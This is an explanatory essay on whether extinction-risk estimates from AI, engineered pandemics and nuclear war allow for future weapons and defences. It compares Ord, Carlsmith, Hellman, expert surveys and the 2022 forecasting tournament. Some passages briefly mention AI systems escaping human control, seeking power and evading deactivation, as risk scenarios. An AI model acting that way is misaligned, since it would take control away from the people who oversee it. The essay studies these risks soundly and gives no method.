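# Do Estimates of Extinction Risk from AI, Pandemics and Nuclear War Account for Technologies Not Yet Developed?

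## What a century-long extinction estimate says, and how it can treat future technology

An extinction-risk estimate gives the probability that humanity will die out, or suffer some comparable disaster, within a stated period, usually about a hundred years. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published these estimates since the 1990s, either for a single hazard, such as nuclear war, or for all hazards together.

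The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance of disaster this century from engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of diseases that people have altered or designed. He published the figure in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and restated it in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. A reader might ask whether it accounts for vaccines and weapons that do not exist yet.

Defences against pandemics and the number of people able to cause one can both change quickly. Ord said in a talk that when he wrote his book, the fastest vaccine in history had taken ten years, and that experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years. Several were ready within one year. In the same talk, he warned that language models could help more people learn to engineer pathogens. So within four years of the book's publication, vaccine development had improved more than expected, and the number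 of people able to engineer pathogens had plausibly grown. Whether "1 in 30" already includes changes like these depends on what the forecaster counted as the disaster and what he assumed about inventions before the end of the period.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People survive some existential catastrophes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and a totalitarian regime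 that takes permanent control of the world.

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on his table of risks, notes that this includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. His probability that an engineered pathogen kills everybody can therefore be no higher than 1 in 30, and it may be much lower.

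Other estimates are based on numbers of deaths, such as those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It surveyed subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, at least 10% of the world's people would die within a five-year period, and the chance of extinction, which the organisers took to include a fall of the population below 5,000. The experts gave a 20% chance of mass death and a 6% chance of extinction, and the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%, according to the tournament's research director in Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The groups differed by a factor of about two on mass death and six on extinction.

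Forecasters can't convert the probability of one of these events into the probability of another without also estimating what happens to the survivors. A permanent dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people, while civilisation might recover completely from a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

Even careful writers don't always separate estimates of existential risk from estimates of extinction risk. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey from 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that the survey may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. He reports Ord's 1 in 10 for AI as a likelihood of extinction, and contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with another paper's judgement that full extinction from a bioweapon is extremely unlikely. Ord and that paper could both be right if most of the 1 in 30 is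 the risk of collapse without recovery.

Estimating existential catastrophe is also difficult because it requires judging whether the harm will be permanent. On one definition that Greaves considers, people living just after a global takeover could not know whether it was an existential catastrophe, because they could not know whether the regime would last. Similarly, whether a collapse lasts depends partly on what the survivors' descendants invent. Unlike an estimate of extinction, an estimate of existential catastrophe therefore includes a guess about technology long after the hundred years are up.

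### From a yearly risk to a century

The estimates also cover different periods. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes one of at least 30% over five centuries, alongside others that run to 2100. Aird converts the five-century estimate to about 7% per century. Conversions like this rely on the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

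Humanity survives a period only if it survives every year in it. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the probability of surviving T years is, for small rates, very nearly

S(T) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

A constant rate of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.1 over 100 years. The probability of no catastrophe in that time is exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly below 10% because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. Conversely, a 1 in 30 probability over a century corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.034% a year, or roughly 1 in 3,000.

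Only the total matters in this formula, so very different futures can produce the same century figure. A steady risk of 0.1% a year gives 9.5%. So does 0.4% a year for twenty years followed by 0.025% for eighty, as we might expect if a new weapon arrives soon and a good defence follows. A rate that climbs evenly from zero to 0.2% also gives 9.5%, and would fit a world in which weapons keep getting cheaper and defences never catch up. Converting a century figure into one yearly rate hides these differences. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* does this for the XPT answers, by taking the 78th root of the probability of surviving from 2023 to 2100. This is a reasonable way to compare forecasters, but the resulting average doesn't show how much risk they expected in 2090.

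Models in which the hazard rate changes over time show how much its path matters. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models survival using the number of actors able to end civilisation and the chance that each does so in a given year. If a constant number of actors gives civilisation even odds of lasting 600 years, letting that number grow by 1% a year cuts the period to about 190 years. The same change raises the risk over the first century from about 11% to about 18%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the hazard rate to economic growth driven by advanced AI. In one version the hazard rate rises linearly as consumption grows exponentially, and in another it levels off.

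The rate can also rise and then fall. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculates the yearly rates implied by the XPT answers on engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. For the experts, the rate is 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from then to 2050, and 0.05% afterwards. A constant rate would hide this pattern, though Clancy regards the evidence as weak because only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

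### Three treatments of future technology

Anyone who estimates a hazard rate for 2080 has to assume something about the technology that will exist then. A hypothetical forecaster estimating the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen could make that assumption in any of three ways.

She might begin with a **fixed-technology estimate**, which assumes that weapons and defences stay as they are and applies today's annual risk to each future year. If she judges that the risk with present laboratories and vaccines is 0.05% a year, the risk over 100 years is 4.9%.

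An **all-things-considered estimate** is meant to include every change she expects, including future inventions and policies. She expects cheaper gene synthesis to double the annual rate to 0.1% for twenty years, and better detection and faster vaccines to then cut it to 0.01% for the remaining eighty. Her estimate for the century is now 2.8%. If she expected the doubling to last all century, her estimate would be 9.5%, so an estimate that assumes technology stays the same can be too low as well as too high.

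A **conditional estimate** gives the risk if a named technology or policy is, or is not, in place. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1.6% if every large city screens its sewage for new pathogens by 2040, and at 4% otherwise. An all-things-considered estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each condition, so if she thinks the screening is as likely as not, hers should be 2.8%. The gap between 1.6% and 4% does not measure the effect of screening alone, because a world that installs it everywhere by 2040 probably has more competent governments in other respects too.

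A critic can correctly object that the 4.9% estimate leaves out future vaccines. The same objection fails against the 2.8% estimate, because the forecaster has already counted future vaccines. The critic would have to show that she gave them too little weight. He might be able to, because "all things considered" describes the forecaster's aim, and a forecaster who tries to include everything can still forget something important.

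Conditional estimates are useful in this field, but a high one may add very little to the overall estimate if its condition is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, tested "conditional trees", a method of generating forecasting questions, on risks from advanced AI from May 2022 to October 2023. In another of its projects, which Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, a group of sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They would raise that to 1% if an independent body found that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030, so that scenario accounts for roughly a tenth of their total.

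### What "undeveloped" covers

People have already written about some future technologies. Ord, for example, discusses defences such as routine metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a new pathogen in waste water or airport air. Another is ultraviolet light that may kill germs in shared rooms without harming skin or eyes. Although the techniques exist, the detection networks and refitted buildings have yet to be built. A forecaster can at least ask what those networks and buildings would cost and when they might arrive.

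People have also described dangers that no one has built, such as mirror bacteria, which would be synthetic organisms with the opposite molecular handedness to all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, arguing that they would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

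Describing a future technology does not guarantee that it will be developed. In 2002, Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanoscale robots as the most likely route to sudden extinction. Such robots would need a technology like atomically precise manufacturing, which ÓhÉigeartaigh still listed as theoretical in 2025.

Some estimates cover technologies that nobody has described. Bostrom's list has a catch-all entry called "Something unforeseen", and Ord's table has a line for unforeseen human-made dangers, also at 1 in 30. A table of risks has no line for undescribed defences. A forecaster can account for them only by lowering the other estimates, and readers can't see that adjustment in the table. So the lack of a line for defences doesn't show that the forecaster counted only the dangers.

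The boundary between described and undescribed technologies is blurred in practice. Scientists knew of messenger-RNA vaccines before Covid, but hardly anybody foresaw how fast they could produce one.

### Why the hazard matters

A forecaster can sensibly estimate the risk from nuclear war while assuming that technology stays as it is, because the weapons already exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the number of warheads at about 12,500 in 2023, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The risk of extinction in the strict sense looks low under this assumption. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would kill everyone, although he expects the arsenals to grow. New technology would therefore change a danger that already exists.

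An estimate that assumes today's technology can capture only part of the risk from engineered pandemics. Laboratories can already make some pathogens more dangerous, but much of the feared capability has yet to be developed. Clancy cites research which found that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, more than access to materials, and he expects AI to make that work easier. He models the result as a sudden jump in yearly risk at some date in the near future. Defences draw on the same scientific advances, but as Bostrom remarked, nothing guarantees that they will always keep pace.

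For AI, an estimate that holds technology fixed leaves out most of the risk it is supposed to measure. The scenario that writers link most directly to extinction involves systems with superhuman planning ability escaping human control, which would require more capable systems than today's models. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 includes a technology forecast. The *ranking of potential causes of human extinction* by the risk-modelling firm Risk Frontiers shows how the estimate is calculated, multiplying about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century by about a 20% chance that humanity does not keep control of its future through the transition. If the first probability were 90% and the second stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 18%.

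However, people who agree about the technology can still disagree about the risk. In the project with the AI sceptics, the sceptics gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and a more worried group gave 88%. Yet the sceptics put the risk by that date at 0.1%, while the worried group put it at 25%. For a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics estimated 30% and the worried group 40%, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

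## How the main estimates were made and what they assume about technology

Researchers made the best-known estimates by using personal judgement, extrapolating from past rates, multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises, or surveying experts. Future technology enters each kind of estimate at a different step, and it hardly enters extrapolations from past rates at all.

### Ord's personal estimates

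In 2020 Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. For some other hazards he could start from measurements. Astronomers know roughly how often an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth, although whether people could deflect it or live off stored food is a guess. His estimate for AI had to rely on guesses for nearly everything. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he had kept his own estimates apart from the scientific numbers and didn't expect his chapters to compel anyone to accept them. He published them because a reader who hears only that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether he means one in a million or something much higher.

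Ord's estimates already take into account that people will probably act to reduce the risks. He put the total risk from all hazards at 1 in 6, which he said is "not a business as usual estimate." He thought it would be about 1 in 3 if humanity went on mostly ignoring the risks while its technology grew more powerful. He gave no business-as-usual figure for individual hazards, and we can't get one for pandemics by doubling his 1 in 30, because he may expect a stronger response to some hazards than to others.

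He explained why he expects a response to AI and engineered pandemics in particular. In 2020, he thought neither was likely to cause a catastrophe within the next year. He expected that as the technologies matured, people would see signs of their power that they couldn't ignore, and that some near misses would frighten them into acting.

An allowance for human response may not cover every invention, since a better vaccine that comes out of ordinary medical research isn't obviously a response to existential risk. But Ord also avoided business-as-usual estimates for a more general reason, which was that he found it hard to say what "business as usual" would hold constant. He said a best guess that something will happen is "just what a probability normally means". His figures are therefore all-things-considered estimates by design, although he didn't publish how much he subtracted for better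 vaccines or added for cheaper gene synthesis.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent the loss of its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last day a deflection mission could be launched in time. A forecaster who applies this rule to climate change has to guess what damage people will be able to repair in the next century.

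Ord's two pandemic figures differ by a factor of more than 300, mostly because of technology. He put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion (0.99^2,000), so the natural risk must be far lower than 1%. This argument works only if the risk hasn't been rising. Ord accepts that it fits modern pandemics imperfectly, because some changes have made people less safe and others, such as antibiotics, quarantine and the germ theory of disease, have made them safer.

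Engineered pathogens have no comparable track record. Ord gives them a higher figure mainly because a person designing a weapon may want it to kill as many people as possible, whereas natural selection favours pathogens that spread. He attributes little of the risk to research that makes existing diseases somewhat worse, and worries more about military programmes and groups that want to kill everyone. Most of his 1 in 30 estimate therefore depends on what these programmes and groups will become able to make.

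Ord's AI estimate begins with the forecast described earlier, a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century. Any allowance for better safety methods has to be in the other factor, the 20% chance of losing control. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it's unclear whether his "unaligned AI" category includes deliberate misuse or a gradual transfer of power to machines. The same commentary quotes Ord's warning that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. If the response he expects halves the risk, that effect is smaller than his stated margin of error.

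Ord's nuclear estimate covers only part of the danger from war. He thought great-power wars effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, more than ten times his figure for nuclear weapons. Such a war could also lead states to develop or use biological weapons. His nuclear estimate alone therefore can't show how future weapons might change the danger from war.

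### Rates carried forward from the past

No biological weapon has ever come close to causing extinction, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated from records of smaller events. They wanted rough figures for comparing the value of preventing extinction with the value of ordinary biosecurity work. One of their three models takes its estimate from a 2008 survey, discussed below, and the other two calculate theirs.

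Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory model starts from an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Gryphon put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged to be about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting chance of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year.

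Their other calculation uses a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. The share of events that kill more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = x^(−α)

Earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons had found an α of about 0.5, which makes attacks roughly three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. At that rate, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of those killing more than 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction as society broke down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

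For war, α is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars that deadly, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. The yearly risk of extinction is then about 5 in 10 million.

Each calculation carries a present or past rate forward. The terrorism calculation uses the current number of attacks, the war calculation uses the frequency of wars between 1820 and 1997, and the laboratory calculation uses an assessment of research as it stood in the mid-2010s. If none of these rates changed for a hundred years, the total risk over that period would be about 0.014% from terrorism, 0.005% from biological warfare, and between 0.00016% and 0.008% from laboratories.

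The power-law calculations still rest on some assumptions about technology. No war or attack in the record killed close to 5 billion people, so extending the curve that far assumes that weapons able to kill so many will exist. For war, Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that these would be nuclear or contagious biological weapons. But they don't let the curve change as biotechnology improves.

To estimate the risk of smaller disasters, they counted 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, a rate of about 20% a year. They then halved this rate because many of the cases came from great-power wars, which are infrequent. They made no similar correction for changing technology in the extinction models.

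They wrote that their historical models "fail to account for the primary source of future risk: technological development". They were concerned about technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons, but they also listed developments that could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude, including better diagnostics, vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance. They kept the historical models because estimates built on guesses about future technology would have been more contentious. That was reasonable for a cost-effectiveness study meant to produce a cautious lower figure, but it makes the results poor forecasts of the century's total risk.

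Researchers have also used past rates to estimate the risk of nuclear war. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman made a preliminary estimate that covered only wars that begin with a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. From the historical record, he estimated that such a crisis occurs about once in fifty years, a rate of 2% a year. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this escalates to full-scale war also at 10% to 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of such a war each year.

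If the annual rate stays constant, Hellman's range becomes roughly 2% to 39% over a hundred years. This is the probability of full-scale nuclear war, which most people might survive, so it isn't directly comparable with Ord's 1 in 1,000. Hellman's calculation assumes that crises will keep occurring as often as they did in the first decades of the nuclear age. His rate would not change if states acquired missile defences, or missiles that gave leaders less time to decide.

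Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modeled inadvertent nuclear war in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). In such a war, one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their model combines the rate of false alarms in early-warning systems with the chance that leaders mistake an alarm for a real attack and launch. It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random around a given average rate. That rate depends on the particular radars, satellites and procedures in use. New sensors could lower it and new ways of deceiving sensors could raise it, so using the same rate for the next century would assume that neither happens.

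### Critics of Ord's pandemic estimate

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 200 times the risk over a century implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism model. The philosopher David Thorstad treats such gaps as a reason to doubt Ord. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), a review of Ord's pandemic chapter, he observes that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude lower than Ord's.

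The power-law estimate can't refute Ord's all-things-considered estimate, because it assumes that technology stays fixed and the dispute is about how technology will change. It leaves out the advances in biotechnology that Ord is mainly worried about.

Thorstad's main complaint is harder to answer. He found no argument in the chapter that leads from facts about biology to a figure as high as 1 in 30. If future biotechnology explains the gap, Ord needs to show that it could raise the risk a few hundredfold. The evidence Thorstad quotes from him is thin: the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007, publications and investment were growing, and more people would gain access to powerful techniques. Cheaper sequencing makes genomes easier to read, but it doesn't show that anyone will be able to design a pathogen that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable collapse.

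Thorstad says little about future defences in his criticism and mainly cites ones that already exist. He notes that public-health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have reduced Covid cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and that a vaccine then ended a global pandemic in real time, for the first time in history. In the discussion beneath his post, one commenter objected that amateur biology in 2085 might be much more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could yet have empirical evidence about it. Another replied that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, so the net effect wasn't obvious, but still guessed that the risk would rise, though not to Ord's level.

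Ord had argued that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them means harm. Another critic of *The Precipice* made the objection about defences directly, replying that the number of people using the technique to detect, prevent and cure disease also grows, and that far more research goes into stopping disease than into causing it. The critic cited rational drug design, vaccines that spread from person to person, and reverse vaccinology, which uses a pathogen's genome to find vaccine candidates.

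This critic then estimated the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by multiplying five probabilities:

- a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible: 1%
- people become able to make it within a century: 10%
- somebody produces and releases it: 20%
- public-health measures fail in all major countries: 10%
- tests, treatments and vaccines fail to arrive in time: 10%

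The product is 2 in a million, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure. Future medicine accounts for only a factor of ten of that difference. Removing the last two steps, so that nobody mounts any defence, raises the estimate only to 2 in 10,000. The critic and Ord disagree mostly about whether such a pathogen is possible and whether anyone could make and release it. They also estimated different events, since Ord's figure includes collapse without recovery.

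The critic's 10% for failed medicine is also open to challenge, because it must apply to a pathogen that has already passed the first three steps and that somebody may have designed to defeat treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite experiments in which researchers modified mousepox, a virus of mice, so that it killed every infected animal and made a vaccine ineffective. The record of vaccines against natural diseases may therefore be a poor guide. But the critic's method has a clear advantage over Ord's, because a reader who expects better vaccines can change the last number and recalculate the total.

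### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known AI estimate of this kind comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe. He broke this outcome into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

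Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would by then be able to build, at a reasonable cost, systems that plan ahead, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He gave an 80% chance that there would be good reasons to use such systems, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than versions that only look attractive to release. He then gave a 65% chance that some released systems would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, a 40% chance that this would grow until people permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

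Safeguards that don't exist yet can affect two main steps in this chain. Research on building safe systems affects the 40% for the difficulty of making them, and responses to serious accidents affect the 40% for a complete loss of power. Carlsmith therefore gave humanity a 60% chance of containing the problem even after a trillion dollars of damage. If he had assumed that nobody could contain it by then, the total would have been about 13%.

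So Carlsmith did take future defences into account. A critic could still say that 60% is too low, for instance because governments would respond to damage on that scale with great force, or because researchers would have better tools for detecting dangerous systems. Carlsmith could not measure either effect. His 65% for capability was also a forecast from 2021, and a reader now would want to revise it in light of later systems before using the total.

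### What surveys asked

The wording of a survey question determines which kind of estimate respondents are asked for, though they may answer a different question. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants to estimate the probability of several disasters before 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report median answers of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. The medians were 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI and 1% for extinction from nuclear war.

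The organisers named the dangerous technologies but no protective ones. They didn't tell respondents to hold technology constant, so the natural reading is that they wanted an all-things-considered estimate. Spread evenly over the period, the 2% comes to about 0.02% a year, more than 150 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rate for terrorism. Respondents were free to count biotechnology that didn't exist yet, which may explain much of the gap. But this was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie caution that nobody corrected for who responded or trained the participants to give well-calibrated probabilities.

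In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Respondents who were asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median probability of 5%. The median was 10% when the question was about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so its probability shouldn't have been higher. Different respondents saw the two versions, but the higher median for the narrower event suggests that many of them hadn't worked out a detailed forecast.

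The AI Impacts wording explicitly mentions future technology, but only as the source of the danger. Respondents have to decide for themselves how much progress in safety to expect. Their answers, like Ord's and Carlsmith's, are now mainly a record of what people believed before 2025.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce that risk, recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

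The question begins "What is the probability that by 2045" and mentions no future weapon or defence. In explaining their answers, participants with higher forecasts often cited new military technologies, current conflicts and weaker arms control, while those with lower forecasts cited better safety mechanisms and the long record of deterrence. So at least the participants who wrote such explanations made all-things-considered estimates, as the question's wording called for. The forecasts also cover only about 21 years, which leaves much less time for unexpected inventions than a century does.

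The experts were asked only about the years up to 2045. Their 5% corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.24% a year, which would give 22% over 100 years, but extending it that far would turn their forecast into a fixed-technology estimate for the years after 2045. Williams and colleagues convert several older surveys into constant yearly rates, which is useful for comparing them. In a 2005 survey, for example, the median was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year.

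The organisers also collected conditional estimates, including one that assumed ballistic-missile submarines had become easier to detect. The median participant didn't change the forecast under this assumption, even though easier detection could deprive a country of its most secure means of retaliation and so might increase the danger.

Another condition bears on Ord's hope that near misses will make people act. The organisers asked participants how their forecasts of a catastrophe would change if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. About 15% would lower their forecast, arguing that the accident could be a wake-up call. Far more would raise it, including 49% of the experts. This suggests that few specialists expect one near miss to make the world safer on balance than it had seemed before. Ord could still be right, because an accident could lead to better safety even if it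 also revealed that the weapons had been less safe than people thought.

Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only what each policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. This avoids the problem with the sewage-screening example. The median expert thought six policies together would halve the risk. One was a secure crisis-communications network linking all nuclear-armed states. Another combined a shared method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems with a moratorium on high-risk uses.

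The median expert thought the communications network would cut the risk by 25% but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. If one person held both views, accounting for the network would lower their overall forecast by about 4%, for example from 5.2% to 5%. A critic who cites an effective defence therefore also has to estimate how likely people are to build it.

### The estimates compared

The table classifies the estimates by how the forecasters treated technology that would arrive before the end of the forecast period. It leaves out the 2022 tournament, which needs a fuller discussion.

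| Estimate | Event and period | Figure | Method | Treatment of future technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, AI | Existential catastrophe, 100 years from 2020 | 1 in 10 | Personal judgement | All-things-considered; includes expected human response |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | Same | 1 in 30 | Personal judgement | All-things-considered; includes expected human response |
| Ord, nuclear war | Same | 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgement | All-things-considered; includes expected human response |
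| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratories | Existential catastrophe, per year | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million | Risk assessment carried forward | Fixed-technology |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction, per year | 1.4 in a million | Power law | Fixed-technology |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biological warfare | Extinction, per year | 5 in 10 million | Power law | Fixed-technology |
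| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war after a Cuba-type crisis, per year | 0.02% to 0.5% | Past crises and judged escalation | Fixed-technology |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war, per year | A range of yearly rates | False-alarm model | Fixed-technology |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% | Chain of premises | All-things-considered; includes later correction |
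| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction by 2100 | Engineered pandemic 2%, AI 5%, nuclear war 1% | Informal survey | All-things-considered by wording |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Survey of researchers | All-things-considered; wording names future AI but no safeguards |
| Williams and colleagues, main question | More than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Survey | All-things-considered; wording names no future technology |
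| Williams and colleagues, six policies adopted | Same | Risk falls by half (experts) or 42% (superforecasters) | Survey | Conditional |

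## What forecasters did with future technology in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards. The organisers asked for all-things-considered estimates. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, calls this a limitation, because each forecaster had to guess which policies governments would adopt.

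For most of the risks, the participants gave separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and they wrote down many of their reasons. We can use both to check whether they expected the risks to change as people invented new weapons and defences.

### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others studied existential risk in general. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier forecasts of AI risk had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction.

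Participants first answered alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, before the organisers combined the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone had to answer the main questions on long-run risks. A few of the shorter-run questions were about protective technology, such as mRNA vaccines for diseases not caused by coronaviruses and new systems for disease surveillance.

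Each team summarised its arguments in a written rationale, and the institute's staff later searched the rationales for the most common and influential arguments. Some forecasters wrote much more than others. A reason that appears in no rationale may still have influenced somebody's forecast.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar describes in her account of the AI results. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores. This probably did little to encourage thought about unforeseen technology, because noticing an important invention that everyone else had overlooked would not help a participant predict the others' answers. The organisers partly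 made up for this with cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. The AI experts lowered their median forecast for AI extinction from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, but Karger is reluctant to read much into these changes because other things were happening at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

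### The extinction forecasts

The table gives the median estimates of extinction risk by 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that row's hazard, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
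| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups nearly agree about asteroids and similar hazards, for which scientists have long records. They differ by a factor of seven or more on AI and nuclear weapons, and by a factor of a hundred on engineered pathogens.

Some of the expert medians come from very few people. Twenty-nine AI experts answered the question on AI extinction, 13 nuclear experts answered the one on nuclear extinction, and only seven biorisk experts completed the survey that produced the pathogen figures. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the biorisk experts as representative of their field. The effective altruism movement has long treated extinction risk as a priority, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with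 9% of superforecasters, according to the full report, quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### Natural pathogens

The clearest evidence that forecasters adjusted for technology comes from a question about disasters smaller than extinction. They estimated the probability that a pathogen nobody had genetically engineered would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

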